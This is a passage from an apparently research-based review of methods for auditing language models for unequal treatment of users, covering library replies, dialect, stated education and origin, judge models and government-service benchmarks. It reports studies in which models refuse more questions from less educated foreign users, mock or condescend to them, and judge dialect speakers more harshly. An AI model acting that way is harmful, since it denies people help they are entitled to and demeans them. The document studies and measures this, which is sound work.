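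No trained classifier did as well as this rule, though "dear" was among the 50 words all of them used. XGBoost reached 55.76%, about two thirds of the gain over chance available from this word alone. Logistic regression reached 53.64%, and the neural network reached 51.92%, about a fifth of that gain. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because the analysts found the word by examining all 2,500 replies, while each classifier had to predict a run it had not seen. But the gap between the two rates of "Dear", 66.1% for women and 48.4% for men, is about nine standard errors, so this advantage can explain very little of the classifiers' shortfall.

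The protocol's word weighting may be part of the cause. "Dear" occurs in more than half of the replies, so the simplest version of the weighting formula gives it a weight of only about 0.56 per occurrence, compared with 2.3 for a word found in one reply in ten. Logistic regression, at least as configured in 2025, penalises large coefficients, and a word with a low weight needs a large coefficient to have much influence. The other 49 words also add noise. These factors don't explain why logistic regression did better than XGBoost on Llama's academic replies in 2025 and worse in 2026.

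Comparing word use directly would be more sensitive than testing a classifier. With about 1,250 replies to each sex, a gap of roughly 6.6 percentage points in the use of a word that appears in half the replies is significant even after correcting for testing 50 words. A classifier that made the best possible use of the same word would need a gap of nearly 11 points to pass the t-test. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* also discusses evidence for comparing group averages directly instead of testing a classifier's accuracy.

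The protocol compares individual words only after a classifier has beaten chance, even though the word comparison is the more sensitive test. No classifier passed for race in 2026, so the protocol did not require a search for the words behind Ministral's 3.09 points. An institution that repeats the audit could run both stages every time, at almost no extra cost.

### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 analyses

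The two studies almost certainly analysed the same academic replies, because their average reply lengths and the 95% intervals around them match for all three models. The 2026 sample emails omit the line stating the patron's role, which the 2025 sample includes, but different emails would be very unlikely to produce identical figures. If the replies are the same, differences between the results must come mainly from the analysis.

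The most visible change was to the word list, which shrank from 120 words to 50 for Llama and Ministral and from 60 to 50 for Gemma. The table gives the margins for Llama's academic replies, in percentage points above chance, with asterisks as published.

| Trait | Classifier | 2025, 120 words | 2026, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Logistic regression | 5.00* | 3.64* |
| Sex | Multi-layer perceptron | 1.96 | 1.92 |
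| Sex | XGBoost | 2.32 | 5.76* |
| Race or ethnicity | Logistic regression | 1.93* | 0.53 |
| Race or ethnicity | Multi-layer perceptron | 0.97 | −0.51 |
| Race or ethnicity | XGBoost | 1.61 | 0.89 |

XGBoost's margin for sex more than doubled and became significant, while the one asterisk for race disappeared. That asterisk was doubtful from the start. The interval printed for the result, 17.59% to 19.61%, implies a p-value of about 0.006, which is above the 2025 study's threshold of 0.0028 and slightly above the looser one used in 2026. The result came this close only because the five runs varied about half as much as expected. In the pooled test it is 2.6 standard errors above chance, while the race result for Ministral's public library replies, which has no asterisk, is 4.15 above.

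The margins for race also fell in all six tests on Llama and Ministral, from an average of 1.1 points to 0.1. Gemma's list shrank by only ten words, and its average barely changed. This pattern could come from a faint racial signal in the less common words, or from chance. The six tests reuse the same replies and much the same vocabulary, so they are much weaker evidence than six independent tests would be. A permutation test on the longer list could help distinguish the two explanations.

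Using one list length for every model is a reasonable simplification, and nothing suggests that Wang and colleagues chose it to remove the racial result. But both lengths are defensible, so an institution that adopts the protocol should choose the length before it sees any results, or report results for several lengths.

### What a null result supports

The audit provides evidence against large differences in common vocabulary. With typical scatter, the 95% interval for a race margin is the estimate plus or minus about 2.1 points. Most of the 2026 race margins were below 1 point, so true margins much above 3 are unlikely in those tests. If race had affected Llama's wording as strongly as the patron's stated role did in 2025, when the margin reached 11 points, the classifiers would almost certainly have detected it.

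The result does not show that the replies were equally good, and it says little about patrons whose names reveal their race more clearly. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, analyse a related problem, in which a classifier reads a model's internal representations instead of its replies. They measure success by the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random text from one group than to a random text from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If only a fraction α of the texts carry any demographic evidence, then even when that evidence is unmistakable the best possible score is

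1 − (1 − α)² / 2.

With α = 0.3, this is about 0.76. Surnames that only weakly indicate race would dilute a difference in the library replies in the same way. Hai and Li recommend reporting "underpowered" rather than "unbiased" when an audit is too small to detect the effect in question.

To claim that groups receive nearly equal treatment, an auditor has to decide what difference would be too small to matter and then show that the true difference is smaller. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, applied this test to decisions about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. Their 40,726 requests to five models produced no significant difference in any of 36 planned comparisons. They had set a limit of 0.067 rank positions, the largest ranking disparity in an earlier study. After collecting more hiring data, they could rule out a hiring penalty above 0.052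 positions. In lending and triage, their test was too weak to rule out a penalty of 0.067, and they did not claim nearly equal treatment there.

Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities in their data to test whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. A library could test its own audit this way by deleting the scam warning from a known share of the replies to one group and counting how often the protocol flags a disparity.

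*Qistas* (2026), a fairness protocol published in October, calculates in advance the smallest effects it can detect. Its software labels any subgroup with fewer than 25 pairs of questions "insufficient sample" and reports only an interval. The library protocol could adopt a similar rule. It could also divide the same 2,500 replies into 25 runs of 100, which would lower the margin needed for significance from 5.4 points to about 3.0 for sex, and from 4.0 to about 2.3 for race, because 25 scores give a much better estimate of how much scores vary between runs. Further gains in precision would require more data. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many samples, as Hai and Li note, or 10,000 replies per model in each kind of library.

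## Answers to users who differ in dialect, education or stated identity

The library audit gave the models little information about each patron beyond a name and a role. Real patrons often reveal more by writing in a dialect, making a learner's mistakes in English, or mentioning their schooling and where they come from. Several studies that used these cues found clearer differences than the library audit did, but two cues for the same group can shift answers in opposite directions.

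### What models infer from dialect

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar, which many but not all Black Americans speak. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested how language models judge its speakers. They published the work in *Nature* that year. They adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' character. The models instead read short texts, such as tweets, and made predictions about the writers. In one version of the test, the texts in African American English and Standard American English meant the same thing, so only the dialect could explain a difference in the predictions. In the other, the texts also differed in meaning, which is more realistic but mixes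 the effects of dialect and topic.

The models made favourable statements about African Americans when the prompt mentioned race. When dialect was the only sign of race, they matched the writers with less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) notes that this contrast was especially strong in newer models, such as GPT-4, which developers had trained with human feedback. An auditor who asked those models only for their opinion of Black people would have missed the prejudice.

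In a follow-up on newer models, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) report results that partly contradict the 2024 findings. They had the open-weight models Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, and one closed model, rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on twelve traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models again rated the tweets in African American English worse, and the gap widened when a model saw both versions at once. The gap also widened when the prompt named the dialect, whereas in 2024 models had made favourable statements when race was mentioned openly. One possible reason is that models have learned to respond cautiously to mentions of race but not to dialect labels.

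These experiments show what a model concludes about a writer. Haq and Saldías came closer to measuring how well a model helps the writer. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and collected 26,628 responses. Some users stated an identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others gave the instruction in African American English or Singapore English. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, and their answers to these users resembled the Wikipedia text less. The models almost never refused users who wrote in dialect, and gave them answers slightly closer to Wikipedia than those for users of Standard English, but more negative in tone, particularly on politics and religion.

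Black users would therefore have appeared worse served in an audit of stated identity but more readily answered in an audit of dialect. However, the dialect prompts were short and synthetic, and one began with "Yo", so informality may explain part of the effect. Similarity to Wikipedia is also only a rough measure of quality.

### Biographies that state education and origin

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) checked the accuracy of answers from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and one open-weight model, Llama 3 8B. They used 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions that target common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Before each question, they placed a short biography that varied the user's education, command of English and country. The study appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, when its models were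 about two years old.

The researchers found lower accuracy for users with less education or weaker English, with the largest drop for users who had both. Claude also declined 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a user biography. Reading the refusals, the researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users and in under 1% of the other models' responses.

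Llama did not show this pattern of refusals. It declined 1.8% of questions from less educated foreign users and 1.95% when no biography was given. Its accuracy is harder to interpret. The table gives the percentage of SciQ questions answered correctly in an experiment that changed only education and country, keeping the hobbies and other details of each pair of biographies the same.

| Biography | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Opus |
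|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| American, more education | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| American, less education | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Iranian, more education | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| Iranian, less education | 66.0 | 69.3 |

Each of the four biographies lowered Llama's score by at least 11 points, and the more educated American received worse answers than the less educated one. Less education lowered the score by only about two points on average across the two countries. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from including a biography, whatever its content. On TruthfulQA, the same four biographies raised Llama's accuracy.

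The evidence that Llama answers less accurately for less educated users is mixed when the baseline is a biography of similar length and style, which is a better baseline than no biography. Llama looks worse in another of the study's comparisons, where it answered about 90% of the science questions correctly after biographies adapted from real doctoral students' web pages and about 75% after generated biographies of less educated people. But those two sets of biographies differ in much more than education.

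### Are stated biographies realistic?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies may exaggerate the results by caricaturing users. One biography describes a user from a "small village in Russia, not much school there" who likes fishing and old cars. They also acknowledge that the set-up is unusual, and few people do describe their village and hobbies before asking a science question.

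Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations instead of the biography. They took 8,011 chats between 1,396 people and various language models from a dataset that records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. After each chat they added the same questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. They designed the questions so that the right answer did not depend on who was asking. They tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, which both have open weights.

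Llama answered just under half of the 102 medical questions significantly differently for Black and White users, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In some subjects, the share exceeded half. The average shifts were much smaller because differences on separate questions can go in opposite directions. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users than men that they qualified for benefits, even though eligibility did not depend on gender. The study's charts plot average race and gender effects on axes that extend to about 0.1 in log-odds, enough to move a 50% chance of a "yes" to 52.5%.

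The share of affected questions would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the team picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results may not apply to Black Americans. The earlier chats differed in topic as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity outright.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested the objection by giving six open-weight models and GPT-4o mini the same 1,666 questions with six kinds of cue to the user's identity. For each cue they ran 24 tests, covering gender, race and age on eight tasks. Stating the identity in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 tests, a real earlier conversation in nine, and a name in the system prompt in one. Stated identities therefore exaggerate how often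 differences arise, but differences still occur with realistic cues. The nine differences found with real conversations call for some caution, because only five conversations represented each group and a single unusual one could create a gap.

The cue used to signal race can also change which race appears to fare better. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and the closed GPT-5.2. They signalled race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or direct statement. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues produced clearly opposite results. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little average difference between races, while dialect and stated race often produced one. In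 about a third of cases, the direction found with a single cue would not have matched the direction found with most cues.

Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race. Llama 3.1 8B, which the library audit also tested, recognised Black users 99.4% of the time when the prompt stated their race, 14.5% from dialect, and 4.7% to 11.2% from names. These names were among those most strongly associated with each group. The library audit's names had weaker associations, so Llama could probably infer very little about race from them.

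A model can treat dialect speakers differently without guessing their race. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers showed the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It may have responded to the grammar or the simpler wording. If so, an instruction to ignore race might not reduce the gaps.

Stated identity is realistic in some services. A patron who wants a simpler answer may explain that she left school at fourteen, or the library's software may add her account details to the prompt. In other services, the cue should come from how people write. For example, *Lost in Translation* (2026) tests learners' English by translating Chinese requests into English at chosen levels of vocabulary, language use and other skills. The level of English had almost no correlation (0.06) with how closely the translation resembled the original, so weaker English did not systematically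 change the request. An instruction to weaken one skill also affects others, so the method cannot fully isolate each skill.

### Newer models and ambiguous cases

Audits of more recent models use different designs from Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, and their results conflict. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (October 2026), AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki asked four models to play people of different races, genders and ages reacting to 600 news headlines. Two of the models, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano, have open weights. The models chose labels such as "happy", "neutral" or "unhappy" on six scales. They gave Black characters more negative reactions than White ones in 82 of the 84 statistically significant comparisons.

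Telling the models whether a headline was true or false did not remove the gap. Excluding headlines about race, immigration or policing did not remove it either. On the remaining headlines, the typical odds of a more positive rating were still about 40% lower for Black characters. This is strong evidence of a stereotype, but it does not show that Black users get worse answers about the news, because the identity belonged to a character the model was playing.

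*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, by contrast, covers 17 open and closed models in 24 configurations and reports no significant differences in the 1,386 comparisons in its larger part after correction for multiple testing. Differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioid prescriptions is less precise because the smaller part of the audit could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

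The kind of case may explain some of the disagreement. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models assign one of five priority levels to simulated emergency calls. For race and religious appearance, the two versions of a call differed only in whether the caller mentioned the trait, and for gender, the person was a man in one version and a woman in the other. The average shift between versions was 0.015 of a level in six scenarios with violence in progress. It was 0.207 in nine scenarios that were more ambiguous, such as a man standing near a monument, and every shift of half a level or more came from these. The team appears to have grouped the scenarios after seeing the results, so the contrast is somewhat less certain than it looks.

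The direction of the shift also depended on the scenario. Signs of Muslim identity raised the priority of a call about a bag left in a subway station but lowered the priority of the call about the man near the monument. Two open-weight models had the smallest and largest average shifts of all eleven models, Llama 4 Maverick (0.033) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.269) respectively.

A cue's influence is easier to detect when the model is uncertain. If a cue adds 0.4 to the log-odds that a model answers "yes", a 50% chance rises to about 60%, but a 99% chance rises only to 99.3%. The cue has the same influence on the model in both cases, but an auditor would notice it only in the first. Uncertain cases do not always reveal a gap, however. In the pain audit, the share of responses that gave the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings, yet no difference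 by race or sex remained statistically significant after correction.

In a library audit, questions about recovering a password are an easy test, so the audit should also include questions that call for judgement, such as whether a letter about a debt looks like a scam or whether a patron should see a lawyer.

### A second model as judge

In OpenAI's study of names, Eloundou and colleagues define first-person fairness as fairness towards the person using the chatbot, in contrast to fairness towards people it evaluates, such as job applicants. They sent the same requests under different users' names. Answers to open-ended questions are hard to score by machine because many different replies can be good, so they had a second language model compare the replies for harmful stereotypes. They call this model a "research assistant" instead of a grader because its assessments are subjective. They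 also used it to identify the common tasks in a set of requests and describe how sets of replies differ.

The method suits a library, which could run an open-weight judge on its own server and keep patrons' questions private. But the judge was trained on texts similar to those used to train the model it evaluates, so it may share the bias it is supposed to detect. For example, it may not flag a brief, simplified reply to a patron with a foreign name.

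Two findings about dialect add to this concern. Kondapally and colleagues found more bias when models compared texts side by side, as a judge often does with replies. Haq and Saldías cite research in which reward models, which score answers during training, were on average 4% less accurate on texts closer to African American English. Neither study measured how a judge rates library answers. The risk is greatest if the judge sees the patron's message, or if a reply imitates the patron's dialect, as some of Claude's replies to less educated users did.

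A judge's errors will shrink the measured gap between two groups if they are equally frequent for both, and can hide it if they are uneven. Suppose 90% of group A's replies and 80% of group B's are complete. A judge that recognises 90% of complete replies and wrongly passes 10% of incomplete ones will report 82% and 74%, a gap of eight points instead of ten. If it wrongly passes 30% of group B's incomplete replies, perhaps because it applies a lower standard to that group, it will report 78% for group B, and the gap will fall to four points.

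To check whether the judge treats groups differently, librarians can score a sample of replies to each group without seeing the patrons' details, then compare the judge's error rates between groups. A judge can agree with the librarians overall and still be more lenient about replies to one group. The auditor should also hide names from the judge and show it each pair of replies in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first.

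### Combinations of traits

Claude's results for Iranian users show why testing one trait at a time can fail. Less education lowered its SciQ score by 2.4 points for the American and by 25.5 points for the Iranian. The difference between these effects, called the interaction, is

(94.8 − 69.3) − (94.1 − 91.7) = 23.1 points.

An audit that compared education levels only among Americans would have found a small problem, and one that compared countries only among educated users would have found none. An intersectional test therefore has to include every combination of the chosen traits and estimate the interaction. AlDahoul and colleagues crossed race, gender and age in twelve characters but fitted no interaction terms. Wang and colleagues balanced twelve groups of library patrons but tested sex and race separately.

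Each combination also needs several biographies or names. The same calculation for Llama gives an interaction of 17.8 points, but it uses only one biography per combination. With Poole-Dayan and colleagues' other biographies of American and Iranian users, two for each combination, the interaction is −0.5 points for Llama and 9.0 for Claude. Claude's interaction therefore appears in both sets, while Llama's probably resulted from the particular biographies used.

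Estimating an interaction between two traits as precisely as the average effect of one trait also takes four times as many answers. With n answers for each of the four combinations, and the same variance σ² in each, the average effect of one trait has a variance of σ²/n. The interaction adds and subtracts all four averages at full weight, so its variance is 4σ²/n.

The number of combinations also grows quickly as traits are added. Weeber and colleagues tested ten identities, each with one trait, and judged it too expensive to test every combination. Their three genders, four racial groups and three age bands would have made 36 combinations, without counting dialect or education. A library with a small budget could choose in advance a few combinations that are common among its patrons, such as older immigrants with little schooling, and collect enough answers to test those properly.

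## Answers to questions about government services

Auditors can usually check answers to questions about government services against an official page. They can therefore assess fairness by comparing the share of correct answers that different groups of users receive to the same questions.

A chatbot can be accurate overall but much less accurate for some groups of users. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) puts the accuracy of the British government's chatbot at 90%, up from 76% in its earliest test. If the chatbot were right 92% of the time for nine tenths of its users and 72% of the time for the rest, the average would still be 90%. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging the answers, including factual accuracy and completeness, none of which measures differences between groups of users. The chatbot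 runs on closed Claude models, which the team chose after testing open models as well.

### How CitizenQuery-UK works

The largest public test of this kind is CitizenQuery-UK, from the Open Data Institute (ODI), a London non-profit, and its partners. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) describe copying 2,781 pages from the government website gov.uk and having an open-weight model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions and answers from them. They based the style of the questions on real posts from Reddit and other forums, and told the model to take its answers only from the page. This produced 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on 16 subjects, such as benefits, tax and childcare.

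Each question also has a persona, an invented asker with an age group, education level, digital literacy, income and region. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-persona pairs twice, but some odd combinations remain. In one published example, a girl under 18 asks how to fund an employee's tax refund.

The team tested eleven models on up to 7,355 of the questions. The models had no gov.uk pages to consult, so they answered from memory. To score a reply, a second model split it into single claims and checked each claim against the facts in the expected answer. If the reply makes N claims, S of them have support, and the expected answer contains K facts, then

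precision P = S / N, recall R = min(S / K, 1), and score = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the expected answer contains eight facts, and a reply makes twelve claims, nine of them supported. Precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and the score is 0.86. Recall is based on the number of supported claims, regardless of which facts they cover. It would still be 1 if the nine claims restated only five of the facts and omitted a deadline.

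### How the smallest model compared

The smallest model tested was Llama 3.1 8B, which the library audit also used. The table compares it with some of the larger ones. The last score column is for a second test, in which the prompt included three sample answers.

| Model | Weights | Mean score | Median score | Mean with samples | Declined, no samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Closed | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.863 | 0.38% |
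| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.840 | 0.16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.797 | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.860 | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.803 | 0.80% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | Closed | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.820 | 0.20% |

Llama 3.1 8B had the third-highest mean score of the eleven models when tested without sample answers, but only the eighth-highest with them. Its lead over ChatGPT 5.2 without sample answers is only about two standard errors, because the team tested the ChatGPT models on just 500 questions. ChatGPT 5.2 also had the higher median, so its typical answer scored better but more of its answers scored very badly.

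Llama 3.1 8B also did the splitting and checking for every model, including itself, and Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. It may have been lenient with the other models too. Claude's median score of 0.923 requires a precision of at least 0.86, yet its replies made on average 16.6 more claims than the expected answer had facts. If the expected answer had ten facts, Claude would have made about 27 claims, and the judge would have had to count at least 23 of them as supported by those ten facts. Either many of the claims overlapped or the judge accepted claims that the expected answer did not contain. The team checked 100 outputs and found only minor differences between the judge and human reviewers, but the scores are more reliable as a rough ranking than as percentages of correct information.

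### Declining to answer

All eleven models answered almost every question. Without sample answers, Llama 3.1 8B declined about 52 of 7,355 questions, and the highest rate for any model was 1.37%, for Kimi K2. These figures may be too high, because the program that detects refusals wrongly flags about one valid answer in 150. Only Kimi K2's refusal rate was clearly above that error rate.

Every question had an answer on gov.uk, so a well-informed model had no reason to decline any of them. But the models also answered when they were wrong. In one of several examples from the Open Data Institute, Llama 3.1 8B answered incorrectly that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. In another, GPT-OSS-20B, also an open-weight model, gave the wrong answer about who can claim Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have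 died. The Open Data Institute concludes that for such questions "no advice is better than bad advice".

To test whether a model declines to answer when it should, an auditor has to include questions that the official text doesn't answer, as a study in Portugal did.

### A Portuguese chatbot rebuilt on local hardware

The Portuguese government's portal, gov.pt, has an assistant that covers more than 2,300 public services and runs on a large technology company's model. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) built a competing assistant that an agency could run on its own premises. It uses Gervásio 70B, an open model that their group adapted to Portuguese from Llama 3.3 70B. They call the model small, though it has nearly nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B. A quantised version runs on a single machine with about 48 GB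 of graphics memory.

The system first compares a question with the titles of official pages to decide whether the question is about public services. If it is, a search program passes up to three pages to the model. The team wrote 125 questions that gov.pt answers and 21 that it does not, and made a wordier version of each. A judge model rated from 0 to 5 how closely each reply matched the right answer.

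| System | Direct questions | Wordier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with documents | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Existing gov.pt assistant | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B with documents | 2.84 | 2.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 2.54 | 2.35 |

The rebuilt chatbot roughly matched the existing one, and Branco and colleagues give no margins of error for the small differences between them. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the model Gervásio 70B is based on, so it may have been biased towards Gervásio's style.

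The 8B models did much worse, even with documents. In CitizenQuery-UK, by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B scored almost as well as Llama 3.3 70B. The smaller model may be weaker in Portuguese, or its use as a judge may have inflated its score in the British test. An institution might still want an 8B model for its speed. With 100 people using the system at once on ten graphics processors, 95% of short replies arrived within 1.5 seconds from an 8B model and within 30 seconds from a 70B model.

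The rebuilt chatbot correctly refused 86% of the unanswerable questions, such as how to claim a refund for a tarot reading, but it also refused about 6% of the answerable ones because it wrongly classified them as outside its subject. A filter like this could affect some groups more than others if it fails more often on unusual phrasing. Britain's Government Digital Service found that some people got no answer because of how they had phrased the question, and its chatbot now asks them to clarify. It answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies only to the answers given, about 79% of those questions get an accurate answer.

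Neither the CitizenQuery-UK paper nor the Portuguese study reports accuracy by user group. Nor does the abstract of OpenGovCorpus, an earlier version of CitizenQuery-UK with 7,500 pairs. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a German public-sector benchmark, rates 39 models on criteria including document summarisation, energy use and political values, but not on accuracy by user group.

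### Turning a benchmark into a disparity audit

CitizenQuery-UK records a persona for every question, but different personas ask different questions, so a gap between their scores might only show that one group's questions were harder. The audit therefore needs a counterfactual test that asks the model each question in every persona's version.

Staff could start by listing the facts that a correct answer must contain, each with its official page and date. They would then write versions of the question that vary the asker's language, reading level or persona. When a personal detail changes the right answer, the list of facts must change too. In one of the ODI's examples, a reply from Qwen3-32B to a pregnant woman wrongly described the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland. The answer to that question should differ between England and Scotland, but women in Scotland with different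 schooling should get the same facts, even if some receive a simpler explanation.

Similar wording does not guarantee a correct answer, so Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, in *OpenGovCorpus*, combined similarity measures with a "Metadata Grader" that takes the persona into account. They found mismatches between answers and personas that the similarity measures alone missed.

The language of a question can greatly affect the accuracy of the answer. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 100 questions about official statistics in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. It varied the country as well as the language to separate the effect of language from missing knowledge. For questions about the United Kingdom, average accuracy was 49.2% in English and 27.5% in Yorùbá. This gap would matter to a Yorùbá speaker using a British service. For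 questions about Nigeria, accuracy was only 20% in English and 11.2% in Yorùbá, so most of those errors came from missing knowledge.

Afolabi and colleagues also let the models answer the Nigerian questions in English after reading them in another language. Accuracy rose by at most 1.9 percentage points, so difficulty in writing Yorùbá was not the main obstacle. But the models answered few of these questions correctly in any language. Repeating the experiment with questions the models can answer in English would show more clearly whether users get worse answers because the model misreads the question or because it cannot express the answer in their language.

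Poor translation and rigid scoring can exaggerate differences in a model's accuracy between languages. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), ten models answered exam questions in several languages. They scored 19.8 percentage points higher in English than in Hindi when an answer had to match the expected text exactly, but only 3.8 points higher when a judge model scored the answers. Reviewers found major defects in 2 of 24 questions in English and up to 10 of 24 in Chinese and Hindi. Native speakers should check the translated questions and a sample of the scores.

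Reading level had a smaller effect in Jin, Hu and colleagues' *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (2026). They had one closed model rewrite medical exam questions in the style of different users and another answer them. The only significant difference between any two styles was between the low-literacy style, with 82.4% accuracy, and the original question with added instructions to reason carefully, with 83.4%. The rewrites kept all the relevant clinical facts, but a real person with little schooling might leave one out. An audit could collect real questions from adult education classes, with permission, and check which facts they omit.

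Scoring answers for accuracy also shows which group gets worse service, which testing for consistency between groups cannot do. When Kearney and colleagues asked whether a user qualified for a benefit, they compared the answers between groups but did not score them against the rules. Without that score, if a model says "yes" more often to men than to women, it may be wrongly encouraging men or wrongly discouraging women.

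Finally, the audit has to count declined questions. CitizenQuery-UK leaves them out of its accuracy scores, which matters little when models decline 1% of questions but could hide a serious disparity when they decline more. Suppose two groups each ask 100 questions. Group A gets 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, while group B gets 64 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, and the model declines the other 20 questions. Accuracy among answered questions is 80% for both groups, but group B gets 16 fewer correct answers.

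### How many answers the audit needs

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a gap of three percentage points around 80% accuracy, with 81.5% correct for one group and 78.5% for the other. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's power), the number of independent answers needed per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

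where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The first term is 7.84 and the bracket is 0.3196, so n = 7.84 × 0.3196 / 0.0009, or about 2,800.

Asking both groups the same questions reduces this number, because a question that is hard for one group is usually hard for the other. The saving depends on the flip rate f, here the share of questions that the model answers correctly for one group but not the other. For a gap of g, the number of questions is approximately

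n = 7.84 × (f − g²) / g².

| Gap to detect | Different questions, answers per group | Same questions, f = 20% | Same questions, f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,100 | 15,700 | 7,800 |
| 3 points | 2,800 | 1,730 | 860 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 620 | 310 |

If pairing the questions brought no benefit, f would be about 32% and the second formula would also give 2,800 for a three-point gap. The auditor can estimate f from a pilot of a few hundred questions before deciding how many to write. With the 125 answerable questions in the Portuguese test, the smallest gap an auditor could detect between two groups that asked different questions would be about 14 points.

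These figures assume independent answers, but answers to questions about the same page tend to be right or wrong together. In *NaijaFacts*, 81 of the 100 answers about Nigeria come from a single survey report. CitizenQuery-UK has about eight questions for each page. If the correlation between results for the same page were 0.1, the sample would need to be 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7 times as large, which raises 2,800 answers to about 4,700. Adding pages is usually better than writing more questions about the same ones.

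Auditors need fewer answers to detect a difference between groups if they score answers on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's scores on CitizenQuery-UK had a standard deviation of 0.23, so about 940 answers per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.03 in the average score. But such a difference could mean that everyone in a group got slightly less complete answers or that a few people got completely wrong ones.

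### Equal error rates and unequal harm

Two groups can receive the same share of wrong answers and suffer very different losses. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people in each group ask whether they qualify for a £1,000 grant, and 100 in each group get a wrong answer. In group A, the chatbot wrongly encourages 80 people to apply and wrongly discourages 20. In group B, it wrongly encourages 20 and discourages 80. If everyone acts on the answer, people in group A miss out on £20,000 and people in group B on £80,000, though accuracy is 90% for both. People who apply in vain lose some time but find out that the answer was wrong, while people who never apply may not find out.

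The same wrong answer can harm some people more than others. If it delays a benefit payment, a household with savings can manage, but a poorer one can be left unable to pay its rent. Mistakes about tax credits or emergency housing mostly affect people with little money, so a model with the same error rate on every subject would still harm them more.

People also differ in how easily they can catch a mistake. The Government Digital Service designed its chatbot so that users can check answers against the official page, but that helps less if the user cannot read the page. If half the users in group A and a tenth of those in group B spot errors, 100 wrong answers to each group would mislead 50 people in group A and 90 in group B. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* cites the second International AI Safety Report, which found that people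 tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems, partly because they overlook signs of error.

An audit should therefore report the most harmful errors separately, including how often the service wrongly tells each group that they do not qualify. It could also weight each error by its likely harm, but people will disagree about the weights, so the institution should set them with the communities concerned before it sees the results. Comparing rates of rare errors requires large samples. To distinguish a 2% rate of wrongful discouragement from a 3% rate, an auditor who uses different questions for each group needs about 3,800 answers per group to questions from people who qualify.

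## Refusals and omissions on questions about governments

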